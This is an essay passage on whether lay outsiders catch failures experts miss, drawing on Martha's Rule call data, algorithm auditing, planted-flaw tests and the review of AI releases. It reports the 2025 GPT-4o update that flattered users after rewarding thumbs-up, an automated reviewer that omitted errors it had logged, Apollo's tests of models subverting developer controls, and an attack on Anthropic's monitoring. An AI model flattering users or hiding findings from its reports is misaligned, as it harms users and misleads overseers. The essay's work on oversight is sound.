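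Staff are probably better than relatives at recognising deterioration, but the gap overstates the difference. A nurse has other ways to chase a late scan, whereas a relative may have only the helpline. Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 raised another clinical problem, such as a delay in medication or tests, and 3,360 were about communication or plans for going home. A daughter's call about her father's missed Parkinson's tablets would count as a miss in the table, but it is not a false alarm. The reviewers also know who called, and may believe a nurse more readily.

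Even with the lower yield, patients and families made 73 per cent of the calls that identified deterioration. A hospital that opened the line only to staff would have a much better yield but would identify far fewer deteriorating patients. In 1,153 of the staff calls, somebody with clinical experience saw a patient deteriorating and felt unable to get a response from the team in charge. These are the kind of unheard warnings that accident investigators find. Martha's parents called the staff figures evidence of hierarchy and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged".

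The share of calls that identify a deteriorating patient is falling. In NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) it was 41 per cent of 5,583 calls, so it must have been only about 26 per cent of the calls between then and March 2026. Over the same period, the number of deteriorating patients that callers identified rose from about 210 a month to about 255, partly because more hospitals had joined. As more people learn of a helpline, some will call for weaker reasons. That is worth accepting as long as the outreach team has time to see everyone.

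### How many would doctors have missed?

These figures don't show how many problems staff would have missed without the calls. A nurse might have noticed the same change an hour later. NHS England introduced the rule without a control group, and hospitals have also been improving their response to deteriorating patients in other ways.

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff are meant to seek help when the total passes a threshold. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81 per cent), the score was too low to trigger a review, but 254 of those patients were then moved to more specialised care and another 994 had some other change in treatment. This is good evidence that callers notice things the score does not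 measure, but weaker evidence that staff would have missed them, since doctors and nurses do not rely on the score alone. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare methods of detection.

The phrase "potentially life-saving" also covers interventions of differing urgency. Of the 574 transfers up to March 2026, 200 were to intensive care or high-dependency units. Another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, which may have been important without being urgent. BBC News put "hundreds of lives saved" in a headline when 241 potentially life-saving interventions had been recorded. Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 1,832 (42 per cent) led to advice and no change in treatment.

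Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, fewer than one for every thousand of the about 1.5 million patients they admit each month. Staff had feared too many calls, but so few is also a problem, because *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule*, an evaluation in one local setting, cites an estimate that poor management of patients with clear signs of deterioration causes 620 avoidable deaths a month in England.

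Many people do not know that they can call. For *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes studied three hospital trusts and surveyed 2,047 members of the public. Only 32 per cent had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know of it. According to the interim findings, the people who may need the rule most and find it hardest to use include isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who speak little English. In a smaller survey, Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* (2026), 43 per cent of 115 people knew of the rule, and many confused it with the hospital's advice and complaints service.

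The call data are slightly more hopeful. Patients from the most deprived areas accounted for 26.1 per cent of the deterioration calls, compared with 14.5 per cent for the least deprived. But poorer people are also more likely to be admitted to hospital as emergencies. Children under 16 accounted for a smaller share of these calls than of hospital care, although a child's death led to the rule.

The patients, relatives and staff whom the evaluators interviewed valued the rule and felt it gave their worries more weight. It is not yet clear whether the rule reduces harm, because the *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, by the NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations, began only in 2026 and will take three years. The government extended the rule to maternity wards in June 2026 without waiting for the results, and hospitals must bring it to their emergency departments by March 2028.

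### Earlier schemes

American hospitals have let families call emergency teams since the early 2000s. Their experience suggests that relatives raise real problems, but provides little evidence that the calls save lives. *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule* (Thana, Fylan and colleagues, 2026) describes one children's service that received 32 family calls in two years, all about a breakdown in communication that might otherwise have continued. It also cites a Florida hospital where deaths fell after patients and families gained the right to call, but the fall may have had other causes, and there seems to have been no comparison hospital. A randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals (MERIT, 2005) found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths even with emergency teams called by staff.

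The gap between families and staff also exists outside England. At a children's hospital in Cincinnati, Patrick Brady and colleagues (2014) counted 83 family calls in six years. About a quarter led to intensive care, compared with about 60 per cent of calls from clinicians. In a seven-year evaluation of the English scheme Call 4 Concern, which began in Reading in 2009, a fifth of calls led to a higher level of care.

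Families seldom call, partly because they find it frightening. In 16 of the 31 studies Déom and colleagues found on the views of patients and relatives, people described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up. They worried about seeming rude, burdening busy staff or suffering for it afterwards, since the nurse they complained about would still be looking after the patient. In some hospitals, staff didn't tell families about the service if they thought those families would misuse it.

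Some schemes avoid the confrontation by having relatives tell a nurse, who must then call for help. People find this easier, but it fails if the nurse is not listening. Martha's Rule keeps both routes, and the daily question may be more useful for timid patients. Among calls about deterioration, 80 per cent of those prompted by the answer to that question led to a transfer or a change in treatment, compared with 71 per cent of the others.

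### What families know that staff do not

Relatives are lay people in medicine, but they are not outsiders to the patient. They know whether he is normally this quiet, whether he always breathes like that and what he looked like yesterday. A doctor who meets a drowsy 80-year-old may assume that drowsiness is normal for her, while her son knows that she did the crossword the day before. Relatives also watch only one patient and may be the only people who stay at the bedside through shift changes, so they keep information that a handover can lose.

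Unlike a naive outsider, the family knows the patient's history. The outreach team brings expertise and distance from the case, and neither would do as well alone.

*Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes a study of 103 patients in which those who said they felt worse tended to have worse vital signs two to six hours later, and again a day later. At a children's hospital in Melbourne, Erin Mills and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of routinely asking parents whether they were worried that their child was getting worse. The children of worried parents were about four times as likely to need intensive care. The gap shrank after adjusting for other differences, but parents' worry was still more strongly linked to intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign was. Some parents may have been worried because the doctors looked worried.

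Alisa Khan and colleagues (2017) tested what families add to a hospital's knowledge of its own mistakes. They interviewed 717 parents and carers of children in four American hospitals, about a quarter of whom reported a total of 255 incidents. Two doctors judged each report and classed 39 as medical errors, 22 of which had harmed the child. The yield by this strict measure was low, about 15 per cent. Many of the other reports were complaints about quality that had nothing to do with safety.

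The researchers had already searched the medical records and incident reports and asked the staff, but interviewing families still raised the known rate of errors from 39.7 to 45.9 per thousand days in hospital. Families reported eight harmful events that no other source contained, seven of them preventable. They reported errors at five times the rate of the hospitals' incident reports. But clinicians reported about as many errors as families did when the researchers asked them directly. The incident reports missed a lot because few people filled them in, so a hospital can also learn much of what families know by asking its own staff.

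The families in that study described errors that had already happened, so strictly speaking they didn't catch any. A call under Martha's Rule comes earlier, while staff can still move the patient.

### Users who find faults in algorithms

If families help because they have information that the experts lack, people who use software in circumstances its designers did not test should help for the same reason. Twitter tested its automatic image preview software for racial bias before launch and found none. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a Canadian doctoral student, posted a picture of himself and a black colleague on Twitter and noticed that the preview showed only Madland, who is white. Other users then uploaded tall images with a white face at one end and a black face at the other, swapped the faces and compared the previews.

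Hong Shen and colleagues (2021) called this kind of activity everyday algorithm auditing and used the Twitter case as an example. Twitter's researchers ran the comparison on a large set of photographs and found that the software favoured white faces over black ones by 4 per cent, and women's faces over men's by 8 per cent. The bias was real, but much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. The company then largely stopped cropping pictures automatically.

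A similar complaint had a different outcome. In 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, complained that the Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit although they filed a joint tax return. New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised how the bank had explained its decisions to customers. Hansson and Madland each had a striking case, but only someone with access to all the data could find out how common such cases were.

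Software can narrow that gap. Michelle Lam and colleagues (2022) built a tool for auditing a system that rated how offensive online comments were. Each user rated a small sample of comments, and the tool estimated how that person would rate thousands more and showed where the system disagreed. Seventeen people without technical training found faults that professional audits had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, the system let veiled insults through and flagged slurs that the targeted groups now use about themselves.

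Later work has focused on what happens to the reports. Wesley Deng and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in the industry who had tried to involve users in testing, and found that they struggled to work out from users' reports what to fix. In 2025 Deng and others published WeAudit, a tool that guides users through comparing a system's outputs, discussing them with other users and writing up what they found. Even without such tools, a large enough group of users can notice problems that a developer's tests missed. In April 2025, users noticed within days that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them.

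Users have blind spots that families mostly do not. A mother can see that her child is grey and sweating, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm never sees the other applications. User reports are a good source for faults that people can see in their own case, but a poor one for faults that only show up when cases are compared.

### Setting up the line

The hospital and software cases share three steps, each of which can fail in a different way: a lay person triggers a review, a separate expert team judges the concern, and somebody tells the lay person the result.

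A worry should be enough to trigger a review by the second team. If callers had to name a diagnosis or prove their case, the line would miss people such as a son who knows only that his mother is not herself. A rule that didn't require proof would also have suited Thiokol's engineers, who could not quantify the danger to Challenger. The organisation should also ask people about their concerns, as hospitals do each day, since those with the most to report may be the least likely to call. Staff should have the same number, because they know more and may find it just as hard to get their concerns acted on.

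The judges need expertise, access to the evidence and enough authority to change the plan, and they must not have approved it themselves. They also need time. In January 2026 the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because worthless reports, many of them written by AI, were using up their time. A review body that invites reports about an AI system should expect worthless reports too, and should ask for whatever makes a report quick to check, usually the full conversation in which the fault appeared.

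Hospitals have been weakest at telling callers what they did after a call, and the interim evaluation found that they need to explain this better. A relative who hears nothing cannot tell whether the reviewers found nothing wrong or never came, so she does not know whether to ring again. An answer also lets her correct a misunderstanding. If the team reports that her father's breathing is fine, she can say that she rang about his confusion.

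Suppose a teacher reports that an AI tutor marks pupils more harshly when they write in the English of their West African families. She cannot know whether this happens outside her class. Specialists who did not build or approve the tutor could run several thousand essays through it in both kinds of English, then tell her whether the marks differ and by how much. Her report would catch the fault early only if the developer had first released the tutor to a few schools. The organisation should therefore open the reporting line on the first day of a limited release and ask every teacher in the trial each week whether the tutor is getting anything wrong that they would have got right.

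## Measuring whether outsiders catch anything

An organisation that opens a reporting line, gives lay people seats or pays for a red team will want to know how many extra failures these outsiders catch, and whether another expert would have caught more for the same money. A short calculation shows when an outsider is likely to be the better choice, and the organisation can then run three tests on its own reviews.

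### When an outsider is worth more than another expert

Suppose that a share b of the flaws in a plan is invisible to every expert, perhaps because they all trained in the same way or rely on the same test results. Each expert notices each of the other flaws with probability p, independently of the rest of the group. One expert overlooks a visible flaw with probability 1 − p, and n experts all overlook it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of flaws that the whole group misses is therefore

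M = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ

One more expert notices a share p of the visible flaws that the others overlooked and none of the invisible ones, which adds p(1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ to the share of flaws caught. An outsider who notices a share q of everything the group missed adds qM.

Suppose five experts each have an even chance of noticing a visible flaw, and a tenth of all flaws are invisible to every expert (b = 0.1, p = 0.5, n = 5). The group misses about 12.8 per cent of all flaws, most of which no expert could have seen. A sixth expert would catch another 1.4 per cent of all flaws. An outsider who notices 11 per cent of the flaws the group missed would do equally well.

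If the experts have no shared blind spot (b = 0), the group misses only 3.1 per cent of flaws, and a sixth expert catches half of those. An outsider would have to be as good as an expert to do the same. Adding an outsider is therefore worthwhile when the experts share blind spots, even if the outsider is quite poor at noticing flaws in general.

The size of the group also matters. With b = 0.1 and p = 0.5:

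| Experts already in the group | Flaws they miss | Flaws one more expert catches | Share of missed flaws an outsider must notice to match that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 22.5% | 41% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 11.3% | 35% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

An organisation with one or two reviewers should usually look for another expert, while one with ten would gain almost nothing from an eleventh.

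Real flaws vary in how easy they are to notice, instead of being either invisible or equally visible. A 50 per cent chance of noticing a flaw is also generous. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) found that individual evaluators spotted between 20 and 51 per cent of the usability problems in computer interfaces. The least certain number is q, because an outsider who went to the same university as the experts may notice none of the flaws that are invisible to them.

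Nobody seems to have measured b for a human committee. The nearest evidence comes from AI models, because researchers can give many of them the same material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Kohli estimates how many independent judges the group is worth with a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

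Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the 51 answers may have been defensible. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten AI judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Human experts may well differ more than these models do, but the same formula applies to them, and a committee recruited from three companies should not count its nine members as nine independent opinions.

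### What false alarms cost

In the example with five experts, the sixth expert and the outsider catch the same number of flaws, but one may create more work than the other, because somebody has to check every concern, including the unfounded ones. Suppose that an organisation's plans contain 100 flaws in a year, and that a specialist needs three hours to check a concern. All the numbers here are invented.

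| | Sixth expert | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent reading the plans | 40 | 40 |
| New concerns raised | 5 | 30 |
| Hours spent checking them | 15 | 90 |
| Flaws caught that the group missed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Hours per catch** | **39** | **93** |

To bring the time spent down to 39 hours per catch, the outsider would have to catch 3.3 flaws, or 26 per cent of what the group missed instead of 11 per cent.

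Quicker checks would have the same effect. If the engineers can answer most of the outsider's questions in the meeting, at ten minutes each, the 30 concerns take five hours and each catch takes 32 hours, less than with the expert. Yield matters too. At the yield of family calls under Martha's Rule, nearly 30 per cent, an hour's assessment per call would come to about three and a half hours for each deteriorating patient. Whether the time is worth spending depends on the harm a flaw could do, so 93 hours is reasonable for one that could kill somebody but far too much for a misleading label on a chart.

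The share of a reviewer's concerns that are correct can vary a great deal by subject. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve automated reviewers on recent research papers in astrophysics and machine learning. For most systems, fewer than a tenth of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. But among the strongest systems, 30 per cent of the comments about mathematics were false in the astrophysics papers and 67 per cent in the machine-learning papers, compared with 3 per cent of comments on general issues. An organisation that sorts concerns by subject can keep checking those in subjects where a reviewer is usually right and skip the others.

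A falling yield is not always a bad sign either, because the checkers may still waste less time on false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave one model longer instructions, its false alarms on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. Its total comments fell faster, from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

Published prices for AI review tend to leave out the time people spend checking the comments. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared AI reviewers, including two commercial tools. The best model caught 71 errors for about four cents each, but it made 512 comments. If a person took five minutes to check each comment, the checking would take about 43 hours, or 36 minutes for each planted error the model caught. Some of the other comments probably pointed to real flaws already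 in the papers, but Litvak did not measure how many.

### Planting flaws

A review body can use Litvak's method. Somebody inserts known flaws into a copy of a plan, reviewers examine it without knowing where the flaws are, and the organisation counts the flaws they find.

Expert reviewers can miss most of the errors in a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, the same three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, adds that they found only about one of the five minor errors. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments,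 which more than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, describes a one-day workshop and a self-study package. Trained reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers, but the benefit was no longer clear six months later.

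These figures give a baseline for judging outsiders. The experts found fewer than three of the nine planted flaws, so a lay reviewer who finds one is not as far behind as that score alone suggests. Each added expert also takes longer to find a new error. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which combines such trials, reports that reviewing a paper for the BMJ took nearly two hours, so a first reviewer spends about 40 minutes per major error. If every reviewer independently notices 30 per cent of the errors, a fifth reviewer spends almost three hours per new error and a tenth spends about 17 hours.

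The figure to measure is q from the calculation above, the share of the experts' misses that the outsider finds, so the experts and the outsider should review the same plan separately. The test needs many flaws, because the experts will find most of them. If five experts miss 13 of 100 planted flaws, an outsider with a q of 11 per cent, who is as useful as a sixth expert, still has about a one in five chance of finding none of the 13. A body that plants ten flaws in one plan will learn almost nothing about its lay members, so it should combine results over several years or share the exercise with similar bodies.

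A test made of easy flaws makes every reviewer look good. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the AI models found nearly everything, so he began deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In the final set, the systems together caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be others. By my calculation from the published catch rates, if the systems' misses were independent, all of them would miss the same error only about once in 6,500. A lay person who asks "What did you measure and leave out?" might do well on errors of this kind, but nobody seems to have tested that.

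Zubeldia and colleagues reduced the problem by planting errors at three levels of severity. A false citation, for example, could be a slightly wrong number, a method credited to the wrong paper or a reversed conclusion. Reviewers generally caught more of the severe errors, so a single average would have depended on how many errors of each level were planted.

A harder problem is that experts can only plant flaws they can think of. A set of flaws written by the expert group contains few that its members would miss, so b is close to zero, which is when outsiders look worst. Flaws from real failures that a different expert group missed are better. Researchers have also built large collections of flaws, but not all come from real mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025), for example, has 713 pairs of a paper and an error that undermines one of its main claims, but language models inserted the errors.

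Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had experts mark the errors in answers to difficult questions in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. In one of the medical sets, the errors were a language model's own. A doctor assessing these answers correctly judged 92 per cent of the sound ones but only 44 per cent of the flawed ones. The doctor's explanation matched the reference expert's for only 34 per cent of the flawed answers. A body that tests lay members should likewise record separately whether they sensed a problem and whether they said what it was. A vague doubt about the right page can still be useful if an expert then rereads that page.

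Reviewers may behave differently if they know about the test. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some careless and others more careful. Some reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones and looked harder. Recchia and colleagues told their doctors partway through that the AI model got only 20 per cent of the questions right. One doctor's agreement with the official answers then rose from 46 to 58 per cent, while the other nine doctors' agreement stayed at 54 per cent.

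Reviewers also stop looking for errors once they have seen enough to judge a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, describes unknowingly taking part in an earlier BMJ test. The editor had put eight errors into a paper, and none of the 300 reviewers reported more than five. Greenhalgh had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more, and got no reply. That was sensible reviewing, but it counted as five misses in the experiment.

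Planting one or two flaws in a sound plan is therefore better than planting nine in a terrible one. The organisation can announce once a year that some plans will contain planted flaws, without saying which. One person outside the review should keep the list and make sure that nobody approves an altered plan. That person should also compare the reviewers' notes with their final report, because reviewers may notice a flaw and leave it out. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported only 27 per cent of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of its review.

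Planted flaws show what reviewers miss but not how many of their concerns are unfounded. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both for an AI error checker. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the checker would find, and they checked by hand all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers.

### Comparing two independent lists

An organisation can estimate how many flaws remain in a real plan without planting any, using two reviews whose writers have not spoken to each other. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

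Suppose the experts find 12 flaws in a plan and the outsiders find 5, with 3 on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the experts' flaws (3 of 12). If they also found a quarter of all the flaws, the plan has 20 (12 × 5 ÷ 3). Together the groups found 14 different flaws, so both groups missed about 6.

The calculation assumes that the experts are no more likely to find a flaw if the outsiders found it. If both groups find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if the plan has ten more flaws that neither group could have seen, the estimate stays at 20 when the true total is 30. When the two groups share blind spots, the estimate of 6 is therefore a minimum. Two expert groups will usually share more blind spots than an expert group and a lay one, so a low estimate from two expert groups deserves less trust.

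Two people can even make the same mistake. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes a project that pays reviewers to look for errors in published research. After the project examined a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, he had his trainees recheck his data. He calculated a 52 per cent chance that he and one trainee had made the same error without either noticing.

When the groups look for different things, the bias runs the other way and the estimate of what both missed is too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. In an average paper, both commented on about 7 paragraphs, only the AI systems on another 15 and only the people on another 9. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of about 49 paragraphs that deserved a comment, 18 of which both missed. But people made 80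 per cent of the broad criticisms, such as a lack of novelty, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. Their comments would have overlapped little even if each had found everything it was looking for, so 18 is probably too high. A lay group and an expert group may differ in the same way, and the two biases can occur together.

Small numbers make the estimate unstable. If the groups had 4 flaws in common instead of 3, the estimated total would be 15, with only 2 left to find. If they had 2 in common, 15 would be left to find. False alarms distort the estimate even more, because two groups seldom raise the same one. If the two flaws that only the outsiders found turn out to be unfounded, the experts have found all 3 of the outsiders' real flaws, and the estimate of remaining flaws falls from 6 to zero. A specialist therefore needs to check both lists before anyone calculates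 the estimate. The result is more useful for deciding whether to keep looking than for reporting how many flaws are left.

### Logging the questions

If a group already records objections and the answers to them to guard against hindsight, it can easily turn that record into a log of outsiders' questions by adding any resulting changes to the plan. In an invented example, a housing association is considering an AI system that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency.

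| Lay member's question | Answer | What changed | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if a tenant writes in Polish? | Nobody had tested it, and a test showed that the system ranked gas leaks too low | English-only release until the developer fixes it | Catch |
| Who reads the urgent requests at night? | The engineers had already listed this as a problem | The plan added a night shift | Real flaw, but no marginal catch |
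| Does it treat people with foreign names worse? | A two-day test found no difference | Nothing | False alarm |
| How many requests arrive in a week? | About 900 | Nothing | Request for information |

Counting questions would credit this member with four successes instead of one. It would also reward members for asking many questions, just as the factory audits could have rewarded inspectors for reporting violations that nobody went back to verify. To tell the first row from the second, the chair should have the experts write down their concerns before they see the lay member's questions.

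The column for changes can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues put one of their AI reviewers on a public website, where users could approve or disapprove of its comments and mark them as resolved. Users marked as resolved 24 per cent of the comments they approved of and 41 per cent of those they disapproved of, so "resolved" often seems to have meant "dismissed". A log should separate fixed, rejected and open comments.

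The team that wrote the plan should not decide which concerns were unfounded. Nguyen and colleagues examined the 283 comments that users had disapproved of, using a language model for most of the sorting. About 39 per cent were false alarms, but 22 per cent were correct points that the author had rejected. A specialist who did not work on the plan could grade the entries a few months later, when some answers will have proved right or wrong.

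Logs can also understate the effect of a question. The reviewer of Wessel's paper, the psychologist Russell Poldrack, checked only a tenth of the studies it covered and found some values that Wessel had copied wrongly. The full recheck that followed found more mistakes and introduced some new ones. The journal's editor decided that the errors did not warrant a correction. A log of only Poldrack's findings would have left out the recheck they led to, while counting every change as an improvement would have included the new mistakes.

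To see whether developers prepare better when they expect an outsider, an organisation has to leave the outsider out of some reviews at random. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a similar trial at a Spanish medical journal in 2004 and 2005. The journal sent every manuscript to two clinical reviewers and randomly chose which ones also went to a statistician. The added reviewer was an expert in another subject, but the same design would work for a lay member. An organisation that reviews 60 plans a year could assign the lay member to half of them, then compare how many problems appeared in each half after the plans went ahead. One that reviews six a year would wait too long for an answer and would learn more from planted flaws.

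## Building a review body for AI deployment decisions

Most people who review AI releases today work for the developer or for one of a few specialist organisations. To find out what other outsiders would add, a company has to use its current reviewers as the baseline.

### Who reviews releases now

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checks a new model internally through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced model designers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The designers and safety staff know the model well, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

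The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is above them. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. Its four members at that time were a machine-learning professor, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. The general and the lawyer were probably lay people in AI, though a general is seldom the kind of naive outsider that people recommend.

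OpenAI notes that outside specialists have tested some models before release since GPT-4, but they usually worked remotely. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

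METR brings both specialist knowledge and an outsider's view. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that METR calls novel. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Newcomers can usefully compare a group's plan with its original standard.

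METR is less socially distant from AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

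OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to test whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, even if OpenAI removes parts of the public version.

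Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also points out that the whole programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

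Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first state law of its kind. The auditors' independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, as it did for the auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat. An annual audit may also come months after a release it should have stopped.

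| Reviewers | Specialist knowledge | New to the case | Independence | Social distance | Lay seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety staff | High | No | Little | None | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mixed | Partly | Some; it answers to the foundation's board | Some | None as such, though two members in 2024 came from outside AI |
| METR at Anthropic | High | Yes, but less with each review | Cannot be vetoed; access depends on Anthropic | Little | No |
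| OpenAI's four assessors | High | Yes, though METR and Apollo have worked with OpenAI before | Varies; Transluce is unpaid | Little | No |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Probably high | At first | The purpose of the law | Unknown | No sign of one |

None of these arrangements seems to reserve a seat for a lay person. Judging by the accident reports, getting specialists' own warnings to someone who can act on them is more urgent than adding one, as an OpenAI release in 2025 shows.

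### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people, partly because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

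The new version flattered its users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous, particularly for people who had mental health problems or depended on the model emotionally.

The warning signs before release were weak and mixed. OpenAI's automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that work had become a test that a model had to pass. OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update.

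By Sunday it was clear that the model's behavior was a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This was mostly a warning that reached the people in charge and was overruled. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, likewise thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its tests over the people who had tried the model. But the flattery itself went almost unnoticed, because nobody had named it. Much like the engineer who told NASA that a cold launch was "away from goodness", the testers thought something was wrong but could not measure it, so OpenAI relied on its measurements instead.

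The lay people in this case, the users in the trial, missed the failure. They could judge whether they liked an answer, but someone who is enjoying flattery is badly placed to report it. OpenAI collected their ratings and preferences but did not ask them to look for anything strange. A trial of the same size might have worked better if OpenAI had asked a different question.

OpenAI wrote its account after the failure, so hindsight affects this case too. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but in its account it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy every time, the decision to go ahead was more reasonable than it looks now.

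OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, give hands-on testing more weight, and add a trial phase for volunteers. These are sensible changes, but company employees still weigh the testers' doubts against the company's wish to release, and the volunteers may be the users most inclined to like a new model.

### Whether staff may talk to outside reviewers

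An outside reviewer could have learned of the testers' doubts only if someone had shared those doubts. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

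The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the dismissals were communicated had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals prove self-policing is dangerous.

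Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can reasonably object to someone sending confidential documents through the wrong channel. Even so, a colleague worried about the next model now has to guess which conversations with a reviewer are safe.

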